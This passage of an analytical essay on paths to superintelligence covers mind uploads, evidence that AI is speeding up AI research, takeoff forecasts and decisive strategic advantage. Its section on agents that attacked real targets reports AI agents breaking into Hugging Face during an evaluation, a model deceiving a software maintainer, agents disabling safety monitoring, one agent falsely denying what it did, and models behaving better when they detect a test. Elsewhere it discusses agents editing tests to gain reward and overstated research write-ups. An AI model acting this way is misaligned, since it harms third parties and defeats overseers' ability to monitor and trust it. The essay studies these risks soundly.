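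Critics replied that the simulated body accounted for most of the behavior. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into steps, and Eon did not simulate those neurons. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington supported the criticism with an experiment. They connected the wiring of a worm's brain to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them, and the fly walked. One reviewer objected that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm circuits might have contributed to the walking, and another asked for a comparison with a randomly wired network.

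Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) later made that kind of comparison with a different model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, without training the network. In arenas with walls in the way, the simulated fly reached 95% of the sources of a smell. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections while preserving the number and type that each neuron had, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. Both the particular wiring and the feedback from the senses evidently contributed something that a pre-programmed body could not provide alone.

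The model's failures are just as informative. A smell activated 68% of the cells in one part of its learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. Software had wrongly predicted which chemical one large neuron releases, so in the model the neuron excited cells that it inhibits in the animal. The escape circuit did not work until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. Biologists knew the right answers from decades of work on flies, but they know far less about most human circuits, where similar mistakes could affect a person's character.

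Flies are also an unusually favourable case. Mineault points out that their brains vary little between individuals and that wiring determines much of their behaviour, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, an emulation without the memories of a particular individual is only a generic model. No fly model has included such memories, and an upload of a person would be worthless as a safeguard without them.

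### Speed, copying and editing

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of one researcher at 100 times human speed. In a month, each copy lives through 100 months, or about 8.3 years. Together they do about 8,300 person-years of work.

Speed and copying both add to this total, but they suit different kinds of work. A proof that takes one person eight years of continuous thought would take a single fast copy about a month. In that month, a thousand copies at normal speed would each have only a month to think, so they would be more useful for work that divides easily, such as checking a large program for errors. Copying also reduces the need for training, because one upload can spend ten years learning a profession and every later copy starts with that knowledge.

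The 8,300 person-years would be less useful than they sound. The copies would begin with the same ideas and blind spots. Experiments on cells or materials would take as long as ever, and a week's wait would feel like almost two years to a fast upload. Running 1,000 human uploads would also take between 4.5 million and 9 million of those chips at the memory sizes above, and the chips would have to exchange signals correspondingly faster to run the uploads at 100 times human speed. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits for simulating mammalian brains.

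Editing is more speculative. Engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, but they cannot expect to improve it without knowing how it works. Evolution built the brain by modifying what was already there, so one circuit may serve several purposes, and a change that sharpens memory might also cause anxiety or seizures. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, accepts that most alterations would leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill.

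Shulman's answer is to experiment on a huge scale. Engineers could imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes in thousands of copies, keep the few that improved and delete the others. Copies would also be much better experimental subjects than people. Detecting a gain of one IQ point in ordinary volunteers takes about 3,500 people in each of two groups, mainly because people differ so much. If every subject began as the same person, and scores varied by about 5 points from test to test, about 400 copies in each group would be enough. If the copies ran at 100 times human speed, engineers could monitor them for side effects over a year of the copies' time in less than four days.

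This reply is persuasive for small improvements. However, as Shulman acknowledges, a change that helps one brain may not help another, and a long series of small improvements could still end at a level not far above the best humans. The tangled structure of brains also would not limit how fast uploads could run or how many copies could be made. Uploads that never became more intelligent could still write more efficient emulation software and run more copies on the same hardware, the same feedback loop that Eth and Davidson describe for AI researchers.

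### One upload that pulls ahead

Bostrom's catalogue of existential risks describes an upload that gains a lead by running faster, acquiring more computing power and streamlining its own architecture. It eventually becomes intelligent enough to improve itself further and keep anyone else from competing with it.

Everything in this story except the streamlining looks plausible if uploads exist. But an upload that ran faster and had more copies would still have rivals if other people could make uploads too. To stay ahead, it would need to reach the self-improving stage before a second laboratory started, or have far more hardware than anyone else.

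Whether uploading is likely to cause a sudden runaway depends on which part of the technology arrives last. If computers are already fast and cheap when the first scan succeeds, the first upload could become thousands of fast uploads within days. If scanning is ready before computers are, the first upload would be slow and expensive to run, and others would have time to catch up. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude for this reason that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while processors were slower. Since then, hardware has improved greatly, but no one has scanned a whole mammalian brain in enough detail to emulate it, so development has followed the more dangerous order.

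Eckersley and Sandberg add, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans could then already exist when researchers learned the last thing they needed to run them, so uploads of many different people could start at about the same time, rather than a single personality starting without rivals.

If there is only one upload at first, the choice of person matters a great deal. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, looked for guidance in how astronauts, judges and Human Genome Project donors were selected. They recommended volunteers aged 21 to 65 who are capable researchers, care about other people's welfare and have little interest in power. They would exclude project staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer, and would give candidates a long training period in which to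 change their minds.

These rules are sensible, but they test people who have never had the chance to rule the world. Someone who wanted power would also have a strong reason to hide it during the interviews. Feygin and colleagues consider it inevitable that an emulation would become superintelligent, partly because it would have perfect memory. That seems too strong, because a faithful emulation of a human brain would forget things as the original does.

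### Breeding for intelligence

An upload could also become dangerous without wanting power. Suppose a company does not know how to improve an upload but can make random changes to it. The company creates 1,000 variants, gives each a week of difficult problems, keeps the best few, and makes new variants from those. At 100 times human speed, a week of testing lasts less than two hours. A hundred rounds would therefore take about a week, compared with 2,500 years for 100 human generations.

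The tests measure only problem-solving, but kindness and honesty may depend on some of the same circuits. If each round shifts a trait such as concern for others by a small random amount, many of the shifts cancel out, and after 100 rounds the trait will typically have moved about 10 times as far as in one round. But if the best problem-solvers also tend to care slightly less about other people, the shifts all go in the same direction, and the trait will have moved about 100 times as far. The company could end up with a brilliant mind that had the original person's memories and manner but not the values that made people trust them.

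The company could reduce this value drift by comparing each new version with a saved original, stopping as soon as the uploads were somewhat more intelligent than any human, or running the rounds slowly enough for the improved uploads to look for safer methods. Shulman suggests long psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. All of these take time, so a company with competitors would be tempted to skip them. Shulman expects that fierce enough competition could force everyone to adopt changes that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values.

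The people involved might make matters worse. If the first scans are destructive and unreliable, the first volunteers may be unusually willing to take risks. The process would also create and delete many damaged copies, and an upload who found this horrifying would refuse to take part. The programme would therefore tend to select less cautious and less scrupulous people before the first round began.

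### Clans of identical copies

Shulman's main concern is cooperation. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, much as worker bees do for a hive.

A group like this would have a large advantage at work. Human performance varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so the group could save a copy of its best engineer when the engineer was most alert. For each short task, it would start a fresh copy from that save, let it finish the job and then delete it. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times over for jobs that take under an hour. For longer projects, the group could save a new version each time the engineer learned something important. An individual who objected to deletion could not match this productivity.

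The same method would produce reliable loyalty. The group could test one saved version exhaustively and then run a billion copies to staff an army, a police force and a civil service. These copies would be deleted before experience had much chance to change their minds.

Shulman argues that some people already hold views that would let them agree to this. Many accept Derek Parfit's argument that psychological continuity matters more than strict identity, and for them the loss of a copy made last night might be no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, slightly more than took the opposite view. A soldier prepared to die once for a country might do so any number of times if other copies could carry on. Only a few such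 people would have to become uploads, because their copies would outcompete other uploads.

War would increase the pressure. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. In a society of individuals, each member would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies once it had rebuilt the hardware, so it might consider the attack worthwhile.

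Shulman concludes that superorganisms make a singleton easier to create. A superorganism could assign a loyal observer to every other resident to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Rival superorganisms could enforce treaties that human governments could not, by forming joint inspection teams and returning the inspectors to an earlier saved state after each visit so that they remembered no secrets. He therefore thinks superorganisms would raise the risk of a bad singleton and lower the risk from uncontrolled competition.

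In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson describes the paper as an auxiliary argument for the belief, which he rejects, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. One difficulty for Shulman is that a group of copies has to update its template from time to time or fall behind, and each update could change the group's values or lead factions to form around different versions. Uniformity is also a weakness, since a lie or threat that works on one copy will probably work on all of them. These problems make a lasting worldwide superorganism less likely, but smaller clans could still be very powerful.

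### A competitive economy of uploads

Hanson has worked out the most detailed alternative, in the essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and the book *The Age of Em* (2016). In his account, many uploads, made from many people, compete in an ordinary market. He does not expect anyone to understand brains well enough to improve them much, so no upload becomes far more capable than the others.

Suppose a skilled upload earns $30 an hour and the hardware to run it costs $1 an hour. Owners will make more copies, which pushes wages down and the price of hardware up until they are equal. An upload then earns just enough to keep running. If a new group of uploads is 10% more productive, it can pay 10% more for hardware, and uploads that cannot match that price will no longer earn enough to keep running. Shulman uses the same reasoning to argue that superorganisms would take over an unregulated market.

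With labour this cheap, the economy could double every few weeks. Doubling once a month would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. Humans could no longer live on wages, but those who owned land, shares or computers could become very rich, while anyone without property would depend on charity or the state. Hanson thinks uploads would have a reason to respect human property, because they would rely on the same laws to settle disputes among themselves. He also expects most of them to find their lives worth living despite the long hours.

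Hanson's scenario has no sudden takeover, but much of the danger remains. Human owners would have to protect their rights in a society where uploads could go through almost two years of argument and innovation in one human week. The laws might formally remain while uploads learned to get around them. Even if innovations spread among many competitors, as Hanson argued in his debate with Yudkowsky, old institutions may not survive when the workforce changes completely within a few years.

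Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how such a market could go wrong over a longer period, without crime or war. The main danger comes from small, sensible decisions. An upload might buy specialised software that calculates better than its own mathematical circuits, and later replace its planning, language and memory too. Each replacement would make it more competitive, but eventually there might be no conscious being left to enjoy the results. In a second version, uploads remain conscious but competition eliminates the "hobbies" that Bostrom had already worried about losing in 2002. Shulman counts happiness and conscious experience among the things that could largely disappear.

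The argument depends on whether consciousness and pleasure are useful. If they help minds solve problems or motivate themselves, competition would preserve them at least in part. Human evolution produced both under severe competition, which is mildly reassuring. But evolution was limited to brains, and a market in mental software could select from many more designs. Any agreement to limit such changes would also be fragile, because at subsistence wages even a small advantage from breaking it could be decisive.

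### Theft of minds and computing power

All of these scenarios assume that someone controls the hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can enforce their rights to computing time, a hostile upload has to earn or buy what it uses, which limits its growth. If computing time is easy to steal, it could spread across other people's machines, and emulation would be much more likely to destabilise relations between states.

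Uploads would also be worth stealing. A thief who copied a weapons designer's file would have the designer's skills, and could repeat a threat or an offer to fresh copies as often as necessary. If the designer would refuse 99 times out of 100, depending on mood and on how the thief put the request, about ten of 1,000 fresh copies would agree. The file's size would offer some protection at first. Sending 1.3 petabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take about four months, long enough for somebody to notice, but a 100-gigabit connection would need only about 29 hours, and compression would shorten both times.

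Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. If defenders can protect their computers, Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer, because many groups could run uploads and none would easily gain a monopoly. If computers are hopelessly insecure, openness may instead help attackers. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect good security to be possible, so they favour open research and free software. But researchers cannot withdraw a published method if that expectation proves wrong.

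## Artificial intelligence

Engineers who wanted to make an upload more intelligent would have to alter a brain they did not design, whereas AI developers can start again. They can change a network's structure, its training data or the behaviour they reward, and have a new system a few months later. They can also run thousands of copies at once, each working much faster than a person. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

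Neuroscience may supply some of the methods, but AI developers do not have to wait for better brain scanners. They also do not fully understand their systems, and do not have to. A network's abilities depend on billions of numbers adjusted by training rather than written by a person. Developers mostly improve a network by trying a change and testing the result, much as Shulman expected engineers to do with altered copies of an upload. These trials are easier with AI because developers can retrain a network from the beginning, without risking damage to a working mind.

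The disadvantage is that an AI does not begin with a human character. It has only the goals that its training produces.

### Programmed goals and trained goals

In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, because it pursues the programmer's written goal literally. The mistake is in that written goal, so a careful enough reader could in principle find it before anyone switched the machine on.

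Developers first train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, which gives it knowledge of the world and of how people think and behave. They then train it on examples of good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The developers choose the examples and the scoring but never write a goal into the code, so they have to infer the model's goals from its behaviour and, to some extent, from its written reasoning.

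Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the agent can edit the tests, weakening them earns the same reward as writing a good program, so the company has made the mistake Bostrom describes and rewarded the wrong thing. Even perfect tests that the agent cannot edit do not guarantee that it learns the intended goal. It might learn to care about working software, about pleasing whoever checks it, or about getting a high score by any available means. All three goals would produce the same behaviour in training, and the behaviour would differ only later, when the agent had an opportunity that training never offered.

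Mistakes in training can also affect behaviour beyond what was being trained. Kirgis and colleagues mention "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers changes its behaviour much more broadly. One of the AI agents they tested found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. Developers do not yet have a general rule for predicting which small changes in training will have only small effects on behaviour.

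Modern language models, because they are trained on human writing, can predict that someone who asks for a proof does not want the solar system dismantled to find it. A disaster caused purely by a system taking instructions too literally is therefore less likely than it seemed in 2002. But a system that can predict what people want may still not act on it, and greater intelligence may not change that.

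### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside study of whether the improvement loop has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They examined scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

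Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's main findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests. On that index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

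Progress can speed up for reasons other than the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If both figures are right, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before. But a similar jump has happened before with a different cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index, across all companies, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later change look larger than it was.

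Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than this. Users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had also reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR treated the staff figures as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering informal polls, and an individual's speed is not the same as the company's. If programming took half of a researcher's time and everything else took as long as before, even instant programming would only double the researcher's output.

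Experiments give another reason to distrust impressions. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from a repeat of the experiment with later tools. Returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. These estimates may well understate the time saved, because the programmers and tasks that gain most from AI tend to drop out of a study that requires some work without it.

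Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed from the public version a majority of what METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Not helping others go faster is a reasonable safety argument, but a company with competitors would also have a commercial reason to make it. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion said the report "is missing too much". METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it depends on companies for access. NDTV also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

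Anthropic's most important redactions cover METR's analysis of the future of the loop, so outside economists cannot check it. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. These findings bear directly on the dispute over whether a shortage of compute would stop a runaway process. But METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it had little confidence in its final view.

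People are still part of the feedback loop in AI development. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though there were signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Helping people design the next model sooner is a weaker kind of feedback than the one Good described, in which a machine designs its successor itself. It could remain weak if the human part of the work became the slowest part.

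AI companies define their own thresholds for how far their systems can automate or speed up AI research, so ratings against those thresholds do not show which company is furthest ahead. Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as "not reached", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, which gives Google about a 30% chance of reporting that it has crossed one by the end of 2027. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in November, according to the blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

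### Running experiments and choosing questions

Several studies have tested which parts of research AI can do. They suggest that AI is now very good at running research but considerably worse at deciding what is worth researching.

The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended tasks typical of research at leading AI companies. In each task, the model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out and reported the result, and the model then decided what to try next. The coding agent was always the same, so a model could not score higher by writing better code. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an advanced AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. A total of 24 human experts took part, with at least two attempting each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

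The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead may be small. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, choosing them better has an effect similar to adding chips.

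The final scores show no such acceleration, having doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Efficiency can rise quickly while final scores improve steadily, because extra computing usually brings diminishing gains. For example, if each doubling of computing adds two points to a score, a model that beats the expert by only 2.4 points on the same budget could match the expert with 2.3 times less computing. *TasteVal* also gives every model its research problem, so it does not test whether a model can find a good one.

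Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing that in *TASTE*. They asked models to judge which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. They estimated that human researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Experienced researchers may have poor taste too, so a model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right.

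Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The result for Fable 5 may also underestimate the capability Anthropic has, since Kirgis and colleagues note that the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. The test also covered only one method, which Epoch chose from those that had worked, while human researchers fail at most of the methods they try to invent.

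Kirgis and colleagues tried to reproduce the whole research process. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed from the data it was built for. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, a separate budget for experiments, and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

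The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data arbitrary, the conclusions too strong and the writing almost impossible to follow. The engineering was much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

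The agents mostly went wrong when deciding what to do next. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and quickly gave up on them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its whole allowance in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same faults.

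The AI reviews are more encouraging for anyone who wants to automate research. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and the agents never accepted a draft in their own reviews. If AI could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgements as scores in reinforcement learning, and the agents might then learn the skill they lack. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they could not tell whether the AI reviewers would recognise good research or reject everything.

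The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for thinking that runaway superintelligence is unlikely any time soon, which they disclosed. I doubt that either bias explains scores this low, but the study is weak evidence about newer models. It also doesn't show how much open-ended research an AI company needs. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, agents that do the engineering could speed it up a great deal while people choose the questions. That would fit METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled on well-specified tasks.

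### Forecasts of takeoff

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027, pass the human level around the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By the end of 2025 the group's new model predicted superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

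In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development a great deal. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

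Their main new evidence was that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Many of the other forecasts published that month responded to the same METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls a date that early an outlier. Even most people who worry about AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be years away. Agreement among forecasters is less impressive when they rely on the same main evidence, particularly when most of them cannot see the underlying data.

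The doubling that METR measured would not by itself produce superintelligence in months. If the pace kept doubling every year from its present level, the next year would bring roughly three years of progress at the old rate, and the year after that roughly six. This would be very fast, but it would leave governments and competitors some time to react. Forecasts of an abrupt takeoff depend on the feedback becoming much stronger once AI can do research without people. Cotra thinks some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and she has also called for much more and better evidence.

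The forecasts also depend on what people decide. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Even a correct forecast of automated research would establish only the first two premises of the argument for catastrophe, not how large the returns are or what the resulting systems would try to do.

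### Agents that attacked real targets

Two incidents in July 2026 gave researchers evidence about that last question from outside purely simulated settings. In the first, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of a large group of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

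This incident looks more like the earlier example of the coding agent than like Bostrom's calculator. Nobody had told the agents to find out how the scoring worked. Training that rewards high scores could plausibly have made them care about scoring, although METR's account of their motive does not prove that training was the cause. The incident also shows how copying can make a small problem larger, because a developer who runs a thousand copies of an agent with a bad habit also copies the habit. In this case, the agents could also cooperate.

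The second incident happened during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It replayed the situation to find out why the model had done this, and described the work in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

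Sceptics can explain this as a result of training. Developers train agents to finish difficult tasks without giving up, so an agent may carry on past limits that a sensible employee would respect. OpenAI said that "benign" over-persistence could also explain two other cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). On this view the agents had no ambitions of their own, and better training should fix the problem.

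Over-persistence fits much of the evidence. METR did not find that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to gain lasting power. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents with several days and plenty of opportunity to cheat did not invent or hide results to make their papers look better, and they abandoned attractive claims that their experiments failed to support. As the work went on, they sometimes failed because they forgot clear instructions about the length of the paper and the time to spend exploring. A safety rule given only at the start of a long task might be forgotten in the same way.

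But an over-persistent system can still be dangerous. Bostrom's calculator destroyed people because they were in the way of its task, not because it had ambitions. A system that treats limits as obstacles becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow, whatever the reason for its persistence. Persistence alone also does not easily explain why one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied what it had done, and OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The sceptics' point is stronger for correction. An agent with lasting goals of its own might resist retraining, but one that merely overdoes its present task has no obvious reason to do so.

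A second objection is that both incidents began in artificial settings. OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at hacking, so their hacking is not surprising. The British test ran with internet access and without the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, which is not how a customer would normally use the model. An agent might also assume that everything in a test is simulated, in which case its behaviour would not reliably show what it would do when it believed the consequences were real.

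The replay partly tested that idea. If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody real would suffer, telling it that real people would suffer should have reduced the attacks, but it did not. The model may have disbelieved the message, since test designers can write anything. Still, an agent that attacks real people because it wrongly thinks they are imaginary is also dangerous, and the targets in both incidents were real. The permissive settings are a better reason for caution about how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, which neither incident can show.

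Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks might mean that Anthropic's training has improved, but some of it may come from the models recognising tests. A model that behaves well for that reason could behave differently when it does not detect a test.

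## Power, goals and the chance to correct mistakes

A mind far ahead of all others is an existential danger only if it can take control, has goals that would make its control disastrous, and leaves nobody able to undo the result. These are premises 4 to 6 of the argument, and they are linked. A mind has more reason to seize power if it can expect to get nearly all of it, and people can correct its mistakes only while they still have some power.

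### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), distinguishes having such an advantage from using it to create a singleton. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the leader must be able to keep the position indefinitely. That condition matters for existential risk because humanity might recover if a state could win any war this year but lost its lead the next.

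The faster all the projects are improving, the shorter a decisive lead can be. Grace reports that in some past technological races the leader was between a few months and a few years ahead. If ability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as able as the next project. If it doubles once a month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as able. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, even against nuclear weapons.

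But a research lead does not by itself give a military lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent with only today's systems, but not one whose systems were slightly behind. Military strength may still depend mainly on manufacturing large numbers of weapons such as drones. On this view, a decisive advantage would require a lead big enough to undermine an enemy's nuclear deterrent, and few projects are likely to get that far ahead.

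In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Paul Christiano made the more general objection that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does less research than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same reasoning, a project with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold jump, so the objection gets weaker as projects grow. A commenter replied that the leading project might need to overpower only the world's armies, or could steal what others produce. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than the company was to get away with stealing theirs.

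Recent experience mostly supports Christiano. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024. Yet in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model at a reported training cost of $6 million, against roughly $100 million. However, AI was not yet doing much of the research itself, and a faster pace could change how much a rival gains by copying.

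Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project could pull decisively ahead even without a sudden jump. He later added a note saying that the argument contained a big mistake. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* still cites it for the point that leaks and spying happen at human speed, however fast the leader is moving. If a secret takes a year to leak and the leader is progressing at 100 times the normal rate, the stolen idea is behind the leader by what would normally be a century of progress.

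Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines how a lead could become decisive without any fighting. If two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. If growth keeps accelerating, a short head start becomes a large difference in size. Suppose the leader's output after t years is 1/(10 − t) and the follower's is 1/(11 − t), which is the same path one year later. The leader is 1.1 times as large at the start and twice as large after nine years. About four days before the end of the tenth year, it produces 99% of the two countries' combined output. The formula gives infinite output at the end of that year, so real growth would have to slow down earlier, and the leader's final share would depend on when it slowed. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow everyone else, but only if it tried hard.

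For amplified humans, even a long head start gives little advantage. If one country begins selecting embryos five years before its rival, its first enhanced researchers turn 25 when the rival's are 20. A head start in uploads or AI can grow into a large lead much faster. According to Grace's summary, routes to superintelligence other than AI would probably need a big project, whereas a small team might be able to finish an AI by combining published ideas.

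The group that wins the race to superintelligence might not end up with power. A state that got there first could bring the other states under its rule, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but if it lost control of the system, the AI might rule instead. Grace points out that AI could also be more productive than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if its copies worked for many different owners.

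### Whether intelligence brings good goals

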